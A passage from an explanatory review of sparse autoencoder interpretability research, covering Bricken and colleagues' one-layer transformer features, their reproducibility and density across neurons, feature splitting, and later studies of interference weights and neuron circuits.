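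The feature also misses some Arabic tokens. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five instances of the prefix "al-" (the definite article), and a different Arabic feature fired on exactly those five. The tokenizer splits many Arabic characters into two tokens. This feature fires only on the second, and another fires on the first. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature's activation and the Arabic score was 0.74.

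The evidence so far shows only when the feature fires. An SAE learns from activations alone, so it could in principle find patterns in the text that the rest of the transformer ignores. Bricken and colleagues therefore tested the feature's effects in three ways.

The researchers first computed the feature's logit weights. Most tokens have weights near zero, but a small separate group, largely Arabic characters and the byte tokens that begin them, has much higher weights.

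Next they removed the feature by running the model up to the MLP, subtracting f_i d_i from the activation vector at every token, and running the rest of the model as usual. On Arabic text, this made the correct Arabic tokens less likely. Where the next token was a period, it made the period more likely, which also fits the description, because other scripts use periods too.

Finally, they gave the model the text "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" and had it continue the text with the feature held at its highest observed value. The model wrote Arabic script instead of more numbers.

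Inspecting neurons one at a time would not have revealed this feature. The team searched for Arabic script in the 20 examples that most strongly activated each neuron. Across all neurons, they found only one such example, on a neuron whose other examples were nearly all English.

### DNA, base64 and Hebrew

Bricken and colleagues examined three more features in the same way. They chose all four because a simple score can recognize the text each one responds to, and they acknowledge that this makes these features easier to analyze than most. The table gives each feature's correlation with its score and with the most similar feature from the team's second transformer.

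| Feature | Correlation with the score | Correlation with the match in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The DNA feature fires on long strings of the letters A, C, G and T and raises the logits of fragments such as "AGT". When the feature and the score differed, the feature was usually right. For example, the score did not count "TGG AGT" as DNA because of the space. The feature also fires just after "5'-", a notation that introduces a DNA sequence, before any of the sequence has appeared.

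The base64 correlation is low mainly because the score is too broad. It also includes hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature, and two other features cover part of base64. Another feature also covers part of Hebrew, firing on the first half of a split character and predicting the second half.

The low correlations for the base64 and Hebrew features therefore show that a single feature doesn't capture everything the model represents about a topic, not that these features are unclear.

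### How readable is the typical feature?

For a fairer sample, one member of the team scored randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which were which. The score, out of 14, covered the scorer's confidence in an interpretation, how well the activations and the logit weights fitted it, and how specific it was. To avoid the main flaw of the SoLU test, the scorer saw examples from the whole range of activation and scored each part of the range separately, rating 412 parts across 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which means the scorer usually could not form a hypothesis about a neuron.

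One scorer from the team that built the method is weak evidence, but the difference is very large, and an automated test produced a similar result. Anthropic's language model Claude 2 read 49 examples for a feature and wrote an explanation. In a new conversation, it used the explanation to predict activations on 60 other short passages, some of which showed the tokens most associated with the feature in the wrong context. Its predictions matched the true activations much better for features than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to pick out the tokens that a feature promotes from a list in which half the tokens were random. It averaged 74% for features and 58% for neurons, with 50% expected from guessing.

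The automated scores depend on how often the test passages include the feature. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the passages to match real text, many features scored close to zero because features fire rarely, while the neurons' scores changed less. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, and its explanation matches all of those tokens but also wrongly matches one token in 1,000, there are ten false positives for every correct detection. A high score on a balanced test therefore shows that an explanation captures much of what activates the feature, but it may still be too broad to predict when the feature fires in ordinary text.

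Throughout the sample, as with Arabic, the interpretations fitted weak activations less well than strong ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that this may be because a learned direction is at a slight angle to the one the model uses. Suppose a feature's activation is 0.95 times the strength of Arabic script plus 0.3 times the strength of something unrelated, and that both strengths go up to 10. The unrelated property alone can produce an activation of at most 3, so every activation above 3 involves Arabic, while those below 3 can come from either property or both.

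Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried to remove the problem by allowing only the activations 0 and 1. They worked mainly with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. One ordinary feature in their 135-million-parameter model fired inside Python documentation over the top 70% of its range and on all sorts of text below that. With binary activations, the average feature became easier to interpret, but some features that made little sense fired extremely often, one of them on more than half of all tokens. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by how often they fire, the ordinary version scored slightly better. They suspect that the unclear information had moved from weak activations into very frequent features. If so, ignoring weak activations would discard information that the SAE needs to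 copy the layer accurately.

### How much of the layer do the features account for?

Interpretable features could still leave out most of what the layer does. To check, Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the SAE's copy and measured how much worse the transformer predicted text:

share recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L)

L is the transformer's normal loss, L_SAE is its loss when the autoencoder's copy replaces the MLP activations, and L_zero is its loss when those activations are all set to zero. The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the gap between L_zero and L, and the one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. If L were 3.5 and L_zero were 4.0, recovering 79% would mean a loss of about 3.6 with the copy.

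The 79% figure counts everything the features contribute, whether or not anyone can interpret them, so it doesn't measure how much of the layer the team understood. It is also too high, because it compares against a model with its MLP switched off, which may be an especially bad baseline. In informal experiments, the team got similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP. Since common features account for most of the loss, the last few percent may require far more features than the first 79%.

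Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, attributes some of the missing loss to shrinkage rather than missing features. The researchers tried a penalty that levels off for strong activations, so that it no longer shrinks them. With the same number of active features, the new SAEs recovered more of the loss, often much more. But their features were much harder to interpret, and the most frequent ones fired on over 10% of tokens.

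An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) showed this with artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. They then trained four recent types of SAE with the right number of features and the right sparsity. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

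None of the four was the plain ReLU type with an L1 penalty that Bricken and colleagues used, and recovering 32 features per dimension is harder than recovering the eight per neuron in their main dictionary. The result therefore shows that accurate reconstruction wouldn't have revealed whether their dictionary missed most of the model's features, but it doesn't show that the dictionary did miss them.

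The amount of training data raises the same difficulty. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026), SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million activation vectors recovered nearly as much loss as SAEs trained on 500 million, but their features took longer to settle. In one model, only 2% of features closely matched a feature of the 500-million-vector SAE after 5 million vectors, and 29% did after 50 million. This supports the 2023 decision to train on 8 billion vectors, long after the loss had probably stopped improving much. However, Ghosh and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores did not rise consistently with more data, so the earlier impression of "sharper" features may not hold for other models and SAEs.

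### Do the same features appear twice?

A feature that is an accident of one training run should not reappear in another. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary on each of their two transformers, using different text for each. They matched each feature in the first dictionary with the feature in the second whose activations correlated with it best. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the transformers' neurons in the same way. Features had eight times as many candidates to match with as neurons did, which raises their correlations somewhat, but very high correlations like those of the DNA and Hebrew features are hard to explain this way.

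Two features can fire on the same tokens and still have different logit weights. One pair fires on the abbreviation "pone" in citations of the journal *PLOS ONE* and predicts the period that follows. Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both give a high weight to the period, and the rest of their weights are small and look like interference. To measure each feature's effect on the prediction of the actual next token, the team multiplied its activation by its logit weight for that token. Features that matched by activation usually matched on this measure too.

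Later work on larger models, however, found that many of the features an SAE learns depend on its starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other SAE. For an MLP layer in Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so any one SAE probably misses features that a person could interpret.

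These figures are for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of activations per token. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In an L1 SAE, 81% of features reappeared in at least 95% of repeat runs, and only 0.3% reappeared in 5% or fewer. In a TopK SAE with about the same number of active features, 52% and 9.8% did, respectively. The L1 SAE was more consistent but reconstructed the activations less accurately, accounting for 83% of the variance instead of 89%.

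The 2023 finding of similar features in two models therefore fits what later researchers found for the same type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing the unstable features of TopK SAEs did little harm to the SAEs' copy of the activations or to the model's predictions. As a group, these features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, though their individual directions changed, so the SAEs seem to have divided the same region in different ways.

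Agreement between runs can also come from the training procedure. In a replication that Bricken and colleagues published alongside their own results, Nanda trained SAEs on a one-layer GELU model. More than half of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder vector. The same vector appeared with other random seeds. Nanda took this as a sign that the vector reflected something real about the model, but couldn't interpret it.

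Anthropic later offered a simpler explanation. Training never gave these features a useful decoder vector, so it kept pushing their activations down. The SAE subtracts the same vector, b_d, from every input, so neurons that are always weakly active give the encoder a nearly constant value. Weights on those neurons can therefore work like an extra negative bias. Every failed feature ends up with much the same weights, which is why the direction was reproducible.

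### Do the features belong to the model or to the text?

Even a feature that appears in every run might reflect only patterns in the text, rather than anything the model learned. Arabic characters tend to occur together, for example, and an SAE might pick up that pattern from the activations of almost any network. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their transformer, which kept the individual weights but removed what the model had learned. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model's activations.

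Many features of the shuffled model fired on one token, such as "span" or "nature", wherever it occurred. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognizable kinds of text, such as code, and the team could not interpret them. A person scoring the features preferred those of the trained model, but the automated activation test gave the shuffled model a higher median score. A feature that fires on every "span" is very easy to explain and predict. Among features that respond to more than one token, those of the trained model scored higher, and those of the shuffled model scored about as badly as neurons.

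The control shows that the text and the SAE alone do not produce features like the four case studies. It does not show which part of the transformer is responsible, because the team shuffled the embeddings and attention along with the MLP. Trained attention could already gather the evidence that a passage is in Arabic, and an MLP with random weights might pass much of it on. Shuffling only the MLP weights would test this.

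The effects on the output are better evidence that the MLP uses the features. The SAE's training doesn't use the output weights or the predictions, so it can't make a feature that fires on Arabic also promote Arabic. For the shuffled model, Claude matched explanations to promoted tokens no better than chance.

Automated scores have the same weakness in larger models. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many cases, SAEs trained on random versions of a model scored similarly to those for the trained version. The difference in scores was largest in the smallest models. Scores fell to chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared, which removed the connection between the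 text and the activations.

Heap and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a random network can pass on sparse structure already present in the text. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives WDz, a sparse sum of different directions. But a random network doesn't build more abstract features. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in the random ones they still responded to little more than a single token each.

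Comparing features across repeated SAE training runs distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than automated scores do. Gerasimov and colleagues found that a large share of features reappeared across runs on trained GPT-2, but very few did on a random GPT-2, even though automated scores for the random model could still be high.

Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the language model. On Gemma-2-2B, they kept each decoder vector close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. These SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones, accounting for 79% of the variance instead of 85% in one comparison and scoring 0.88 instead of 0.90 for interpretability in another. However, the constraint still left a lot of room for learning. A vector can have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction and 0.6 to a new, learned direction, and the encoder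 had no such constraint. When the researchers froze the decoder or the encoder completely, the SAE accounted for only about 60% of the variance. The experiment is good evidence against relying on standard scores, but weaker evidence that trained SAEs learn nothing.

For the one-layer model, the case for the four features rests mainly on experiments in which the team removed them or held their activations high. The typical feature has less support. The evidence that it is interpretable comes from one human scorer and from automated tests, one of which also favored the shuffled model.

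### Chains of features through the generated text

In a one-layer model, one feature can activate another only through the text the model generates. The first feature raises the logit of some token, the model outputs that token, and the token activates the second feature at the next position. Bricken and colleagues compare these chains to finite state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states.

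The shortest chain has a single feature, which promotes tokens that activate it again. For example, a base64 feature promotes fragments such as "Qg", which are also base64. A chain of two features produces variable names in capitals, such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. One feature fires on words in capitals and promotes an underscore, and the other fires on the underscore and promotes another word in capitals.

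Chinese text also needs two features. Common characters have their own token, while rarer ones are split into two tokens. One feature fires on the first half of a split character and promotes possible second halves. The other fires whenever a character is complete and promotes either a whole character or the first half of one.

HTML, the markup language of web pages, involves four features in the smallest dictionary:

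| The feature fires on | It promotes |
|---|---|
| an opening bracket, `<` | the name of a tag, such as `div` |
| the name of a tag | a closing bracket, `>` |
| a closing bracket | a line break or indentation |
| a line break or indentation | an opening bracket |

Following the chain produces text like `<div>`, a new line, and then `<span>`. This simplified picture doesn't cover, for example, what happens when a tag contains a link. Larger dictionaries also divide each of these features into several more specific ones.

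During training, the next token always came from the data, whatever the model had predicted, so the model learned each feature because it was useful by itself, not because it worked with the others. The chains exist because real text alternates between capitalized words and underscores, or between brackets and tag names. Bricken and colleagues point out that a model trained on its own output, as in reinforcement learning, might develop features that are adapted to one another.

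In the larger dictionaries, some chains of features appear to store a particular phrase. One example is "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which appears in many open-source software licenses and which the model probably saw many times in training. Each feature in that chain responds to one point in the phrase and promotes the next piece. The model has only 512 neurons for all of English, program code and dozens of other kinds of text, so it can hardly have any dedicated to a single legal formula. Bricken and colleagues think it stores the phrase in superposition, and that the features involved are therefore likely to be very noisy.

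## How is one feature spread across the neurons?

The decoder vector of an SAE feature has one coefficient for each neuron. In the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied, the three coefficients with the largest magnitude are all negative, and 27 of the 512 neurons have a coefficient with a magnitude of at least 0.1.

Because decoder vectors have length 1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. If every neuron contributed equally, each coefficient would be 0.044. In a random direction, the coefficients of about 12 neurons would reach 0.1. So the Arabic feature is somewhat more concentrated than a random direction, but far from concentrated in one neuron.

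The feature can have negative coefficients, even though a ReLU neuron's activation never falls below zero, because the SAE adds its features to a constant vector. If the constant for some neuron is 0.5 and the feature's coefficient is −0.15, a feature activation of 3 lowers the copied activation to 0.05. Arabic text therefore shows up partly as neurons firing less than usual.

Bricken and colleagues also looked for the neuron whose activations correlated best with the Arabic feature's, to check whether one neuron mostly represents the feature and the others only refine it. The neuron they found responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic as a small part. The same neuron is the best match for the Hebrew feature, with a correlation of only 0.1. The best match for the base64 feature, at 0.18, also fires on code, HTML labels and parts of URLs. Features for different languages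 can share a neuron and seldom interfere, because a passage is rarely in two languages at once.

### Most features in GELU-1L are dense

To see how typical this is, Nanda trained an SAE on the 2,048 neurons of GELU-1L. For each feature, Nanda squared the decoder coefficients and computed what share of the total came from the largest one and what share from the next nine. Leaving out features that almost never fire, the results were:

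- About 4% of features rest on one neuron, which has more than 35% of the total, while the next nine have less than 10%.
- About 92% are dense, meaning that the top ten neurons together have less than 35%.
- The remaining 4% rest on roughly ten neurons.

Three invented features show how the measure works:

| Decoder coefficients | Top neuron | Next nine | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on one neuron, the rest spread evenly | 64% | 0.2% | One neuron |
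| 0.25 on each of ten neurons, the rest spread evenly | 6% | 56% | About ten |
| 0.1 on each of 100 neurons | 1% | 9% | Dense |

The result surprised Nanda, who had expected many features to each depend on a few neurons. Only some of the neurons fire on any one input, so an SAE could do well by learning particular neurons or small groups of them. Nanda could also see how one neuron might compute a feature: it could add up evidence and fire once the total passes a threshold. Up to ten neurons might do this together. It was much less clear to Nanda what hundreds of nonlinear neurons were doing for one feature.

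"Dense" covers a wide range here. In a random direction, the top ten of 2,048 neurons would account for about 5% of the total. A feature whose top ten account for 30% still counts as dense, even though it is far from random.

### The neuron axes still matter

Nanda tested for this kind of departure from randomness by computing the kurtosis of a feature's 2,048 decoder coefficients. ROTATE applies the same measure to token scores. If the neuron axes had no special role, the coefficients would look like draws from a bell curve, and their kurtosis would be near 0. It would be about 2,040 for a feature on a single neuron and about 16 for the invented feature with 100 equal coefficients, so a feature can be dense and still have a kurtosis well above 0.

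In GELU-1L, nearly every feature scored above a random baseline, and the highest score was about 1,700. The neuron basis is therefore special even for features that no small group of neurons can account for.

However, high kurtosis doesn't show that each feature has its own preferred neurons, because some neurons may have larger activations than others. Suppose that 5% of neurons have activations five times as large as the rest, and that each coefficient is a random number scaled by the size of its neuron's activations. Every feature would then have a kurtosis of about 17, and the largest coefficients would be on much the same neurons for all features.

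### Detecting a feature and representing it

Autoencoders often use the same vector to detect a feature and to rebuild it. Bricken and colleagues let the encoder and decoder vectors differ, as did Nanda. In GELU-1L, Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's two vectors.

A feature's encoder and decoder vectors differ because features overlap. Suppose that feature A has the decoder vector (1, 0) and feature B has (0.8, 0.6). When only B is active, with activation 1, the neurons' activation vector is (0.8, 0.6). Projecting it onto A's decoder vector gives 0.8, almost as if A were active. The encoder vector (1, −1.33) for A instead gives 1 when only A is active with activation 1, and 0 when only B is. Its cosine similarity with A's decoder vector is 0.6.

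But the correction amplifies random noise in the activations by a factor of 1.67, the length of the new encoder vector. The more two features overlap, the further the encoder vector has to turn and the more it amplifies the noise.

Bricken and colleagues saw this pattern among three features that respond to different kinds of base64 text. The features' decoder vectors are similar, and their encoder vectors are also similar but point further apart. Nanda measured density on decoder vectors because a large encoder coefficient may mean either that the neuron helps represent the feature or that it helps rule out a similar one.

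### Most directions cannot affect the output

W_out maps GELU-1L's 2,048 neurons to a residual stream of width 512, so at least 1,536 dimensions of the activation space, or 75%, lie in its null space. Changes along these dimensions have no effect on the residual stream, and they cannot affect the predictions either, because the neurons in a one-layer model affect the predictions only through W_out. The null space takes up the same share in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues.

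In a small example, four neurons write to one coordinate with weights 1, 1, 2 and −1. The activations (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) both produce an output of 2, so their difference, (1, 1, −1, 0), is in the null space.

An SAE trained on the neurons still has to reconstruct all four activations, and Nanda pointed out that it uses much of its capacity to represent differences that have no effect. He suggested training on the layer's output instead, which would also make the SAE four times smaller. But the output isn't expressed in neuron coordinates, so this SAE would no longer show how a feature is spread across the neurons.

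The axis of a single neuron also lies mostly in the null space, so the 75% share does not mean that 75% of each feature is wasted. In the tiny example, the shares for the four neurons are 6/7, 6/7, 3/7 and 6/7, which average 3/4. In GELU-1L, the share varied between features much more than it would in a random subspace, which suggests that training has aligned W_out with some features more than others.

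Because of the null space, features with the same effect can have different densities. In the example, one direction uses two neurons and the other uses one, but both outputs are 2. The squared coefficients describe how the neurons' activations vary with a feature, not how many neurons the prediction depends on. A more direct test would keep only a feature's ten largest coefficients and measure how much of its effect on the logits remains.

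### Could the SAE be creating the density?

Nanda could not rule out that the true features are much sparser across neurons and that the SAE learned noisy versions of them. If a true feature lies on one neuron and the SAE's error spreads thinly over the others, the top neuron's share is the square of the cosine between the learned and true directions. A share below 35% would require a cosine below 0.59, which is a large error. But SAEs can make large errors. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, several recent types of SAE missed most of the true directions even though they reconstructed the activations quite well.

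An SAE can also produce a dense feature by merging several features. If it uses a single direction for 100 related features that each have their own neuron, that direction has a coefficient of 0.1 on each of the 100 neurons, like the third feature in the table.

For the four case studies, Bricken and colleagues compared activations as well as coefficient sizes, and found no neuron that closely tracked any of the features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) found much the same in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model, where 82% of SAE features had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. When the researchers inspected the best-matching neurons for a random set of features, they saw almost no resemblance in meaning. These comparisons make it unlikely that most features are represented by a single neuron, but they don't show whether a feature is spread across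 ten neurons or a thousand.

The strongest evidence that some features align with single neurons comes from transcoders, which are trained to predict the MLP layer's output from its input rather than reconstruct its activations. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Piotrowski, 2026) searched 13 public transcoders for features whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the corresponding weights of a single neuron. In late layers, these "neuron features" account for more than half of all feature activations.

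Neuron features also reappear across training runs and account for most of the transcoders' faithfulness to the original model. The other features vary more between runs and stay closer to their random starting weights. They also do not match the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix describing how small changes in the layer's input change its output. Some of what looks like structure spread over many neurons may therefore come from training the transcoder. Piotrowski does not conclude that all of it does, and calls for better methods to find the non-neuron structure that the model uses.

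This result does not necessarily conflict with Nanda's 4%, because Nanda counted features and Piotrowski counted activations. Suppose that 4 of every 100 features each rest on a single neuron and fire on 25% of tokens, while the other 96 fire on 1%. The four would then produce just over half of all activations. Piotrowski also made the comparison in the residual stream, where the null space is no longer present. The 92% figure is best read as describing one SAE's dictionary. There is stronger evidence that features such as Arabic script have no neuron of their own.

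### Related features lie close together

Bricken and colleagues found that feature directions in the one-layer language model form clusters. They plotted the decoder vectors on a plane using UMAP, a method that keeps near neighbors together, and saw tight groups for base64, Arabic script and many other kinds of text. Earlier work on toy models had suggested instead that features in superposition push one another apart until their directions are roughly evenly spaced.

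The clusters become more detailed as the dictionary grows. With 512 features, one feature fires on all base64 text. With 4,096, there are three base64 features, and with 16,384 there are many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Of the three base64 features, one fires more on letters and another more on digits. These two promote nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature promotes digits much less. This is because the tokenizer merges two digits in a row into one token, so a token that contains a single digit is never followed by another digit.

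The team was not looking for different kinds of base64, and at first they saw no obvious pattern in when the third feature fired. Then they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its top examples all contained stretches that decode to readable text, while none of the top examples for the other two features did.

Splitting also explains some strange features in small dictionaries, such as one that fires on every token " P" at the start of a word. Such a feature would be a poor use of the MLP, because the direct path from embedding to unembedding can already adjust the prediction for a given token. Larger dictionaries show that the small one had merged many features, each for " P" in a different context and with different effects on the logits. Features can both split and merge from one dictionary size to the next, so the process isn't a simple tree.

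Bricken and colleagues give two reasons why features might cluster. Related features may often be active together, or they may have similar effects on the output. The team suspects the second reason is more important. For example, features for periods in different contexts all promote a space followed by a capital letter, so they are likely to use similar patterns of neurons. Interference between features is also less harmful when their effects are similar. If the model partly represents a base64 letter as a base64 digit, it still predicts base64.

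The clusters do not show how many features there are. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return a definite set of very specific features, which smaller dictionaries summarize. The researchers also accept that some features may form a continuous family instead of separate directions. An SAE could then keep splitting the family more finely, and there would be no correct number of features.

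### Why "the" in physics might need its own feature

Many of the split features are token-in-context features. One of the larger dictionaries has more than 100 features that respond mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. Bricken and colleagues had not expected this, because "the" means the same thing in physics as in mathematics. Separate features make more obvious sense for "die", which is an article in German and a verb in English.

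The features are easier to understand as predictions of what comes next. In the smallest dictionary, a feature for "the" in mathematical text promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem". It also fires on "this" and "special", which can come before the same kinds of phrase, so "a mathematical noun phrase comes next" may describe it better. In a larger dictionary, the version for machine learning promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and the version for gravitation and field theory promotes "Lagrangian" and "spacetime".

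The model can't always make do with fewer features, one for "the" and another for physics, because it can only add their logit weights. Adding logits multiplies the odds of a token relative to the alternatives. If "the" makes "Lagrangian" 5 times as likely relative to some common word, and physics makes it 20 times as likely, together they make it 100 times as likely. If the true factor for "the" in physics is 1,000, the two features fall short by a factor of 10, or 2.3 in logits. Raising either feature's weight would worsen the predictions where that feature occurs alone. A separate feature for the combination can add the missing 2.3.

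The SAE could also learn such a feature even if the model doesn't have it. Suppose the model has only the two general features, with directions at right angles, and both are active with activation 1. Representing them separately gives an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them reproduces the same vector with an activation of 1.41, which gives a penalty of 1.41λ. The L1 penalty therefore favors combined features.

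Bricken and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the model represents combinations to some extent. The split features' more specific predictions are weak evidence for this, because adding a "the" feature to a machine learning feature would also put "dataset" and "classifier" among the top predictions. Their argument about " P" is more persuasive. Responding to a token and its context together is another conjunction, which an MLP is well suited to compute.

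In a one-layer model, one could check whether an individual combined feature only merges two others by comparing their logit weights. A feature's logit weights depend linearly on its direction, apart from the final LayerNorm, so a merged feature's logit weights should be a weighted sum of those of the other two. A large and useful difference from that sum would be evidence that the model treats the combination separately.

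### Interference in the logit weights

Reading logit weights this closely requires separating the useful ones from the accidental ones. In the model of Bricken and colleagues, a feature reaches the logits through a residual stream with only 128 dimensions, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the model cannot set all those weights independently. Among 50,000 random directions in 128 dimensions, the closest to any given feature would have a cosine similarity of about 0.36 with it. A feature that usefully promotes ten tokens will therefore also promote some others by accident, through what are called interference weights.

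The Arabic features in the team's two transformers fit this account. Although they fire on much the same tokens, their logit weights have a correlation of only 0.23. Both strongly promote Arabic tokens, but their weights on other tokens are only weakly related.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced the pattern in a network small enough to check every weight. It compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to recover them:

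output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature is active 2% of the time. The entries of WᵀW are the effective weights between features, and ideally each feature would connect only to itself. To identify interference, the team removed each weight and measured the change in loss. As in the language model, most weights clustered near zero, with the useful ones off to one side. In a second network trained from another random seed, the useful weights were also large, but the interference weights were unrelated to those in the first. Longer training made the useful weights agree perfectly across the two networks, but the interference remained.

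A simple cutoff can't separate useful weights from interference, because the useful weights aren't always larger. For the base64 feature, the useful weights of tokens such as "fr" are small and overlap with the interference, because these tokens can occur in ordinary text as well as in base64. Olah and colleagues got a similar overlap in a second toy model, in which features had to influence one another through a sparse random matrix instead of only reproducing themselves.

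*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) then found interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. The model has 1,024 ReLU neurons, a residual stream of width 256, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no LayerNorm. To complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", it must predict "E" after the token "IN". But on the direct path from embedding to unembedding, the largest weight from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The direct path involves only tokens, so errors in finding features cannot explain this example.

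The weight survives because it hardly matters. To measure how much a weight w from a token or feature to a logit affects the predictions, Turner and colleagues used

effect = ½ · w² · average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. If s is 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effect of 0.000002. A weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 10% has an effect of 0.011, more than 5,000 times as much. When the team sorted the weights from "IN" by effect instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

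The size of a weight was still a good guide for some features. The largest weights of a Chinese-text feature were on Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages had its largest weights on Arabic tokens. Sorting by effect moved the Arabic tokens down, but some harmful weights remained near the top. Logit weights are therefore more reliable when combined with a check of how often the promoted tokens are plausible.

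The whole model was still complex after interference was removed. Writing out every connection between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits gave 331 million weights for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the cross-entropy loss by only 0.01 nats. But nearly half of a random sample of weights helped the predictions at least slightly, and the team estimated that keeping 90% of the total benefit would still take about 8 million weights, or 2.4% of the total.

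The model was also trained on only about 98 million tokens, compared with 100 billion for the models of Bricken and colleagues, and its loss was still falling. The share of weights that are interference could differ in a model trained for longer.

### Groups and circuits of neurons in larger models

Two studies of larger models found that small groups of neurons can reveal a good deal about a model, although they should reveal little if most features are dense.

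Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for neurons that fire together. They collected activation vectors from many tokens as the columns of a matrix A and approximated it as

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, written as a combination of neurons. The entries of Y, which cannot be negative, give the strength of each feature at each token. After each update, the method keeps only the largest coefficients in every column of Z and sets the others to zero.

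More than 75% of the resulting features responded more strongly to sentences about their concept than to neutral ones. Amplifying these features steered a model's generated text better than amplifying features from public SAEs did.

Related features can share neurons. For example, the features for days of the week share a core set of neurons, and each day also has some neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core neurons raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Thursday raised the logit of "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered the logits of most of the other days.

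This structure would produce both clusters and splitting. Suppose each day uses ten core neurons and five of its own, all with equal coefficients. Any two days then have a cosine similarity of 10/15, or 0.67. A small dictionary could represent the core with one feature for "day of the week", and a larger one could separate the days. Shafran and colleagues take their results as evidence that splitting reflects how the model combines neurons and is not necessarily a by-product of SAE training.

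The study is weaker evidence against density, because its method forces every feature to be sparse. It shows that sparse groups of neurons can detect and steer concepts, but it doesn't rule out that the model's features also involve other neurons. The team also used fewer than 500 features at a time, so the groups may cover mainly common and broad concepts.

Arora and colleagues studied neurons directly rather than looking for features. They asked how many neurons the open model Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verbs, then kept the top neurons and replaced each remaining neuron's activation with its average.

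About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 reproduced the model's normal preference almost perfectly. Removing those 200 almost eliminated the preference. Circuits made of SAE features had to be about as large. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP's output. Circuits were 100 times larger in these coordinates, which, like those of the residual stream, have no special status. The method of estimating contributions also mattered, since SAE features still had a small advantage over neurons with an older method.

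A small circuit does not require sparse features. Replacing a neuron's activation with its average removes only the part that varies with the input, and the inputs in this task differ in little besides whether the subject is singular or plural. A dense feature might affect hundreds of neurons, of which only some have output vectors that separate "is" from "are". Still, the result shows that a modest number of neurons can often explain a specific behavior, whether the underlying features are sparse or dense.

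A list of 200 neurons is also not yet an explanation, a limitation Arora and colleagues acknowledge. In another task, the model had to complete a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and their method selected 257 neurons. The team sorted 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, and changing any other group except "state" also changed its top prediction.

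### What carries over to small models

Turner and colleagues found interference weights in a small model. Clusters and splitting also first appeared in a one-layer model. It is less clear whether small models have equally compact neuron circuits.

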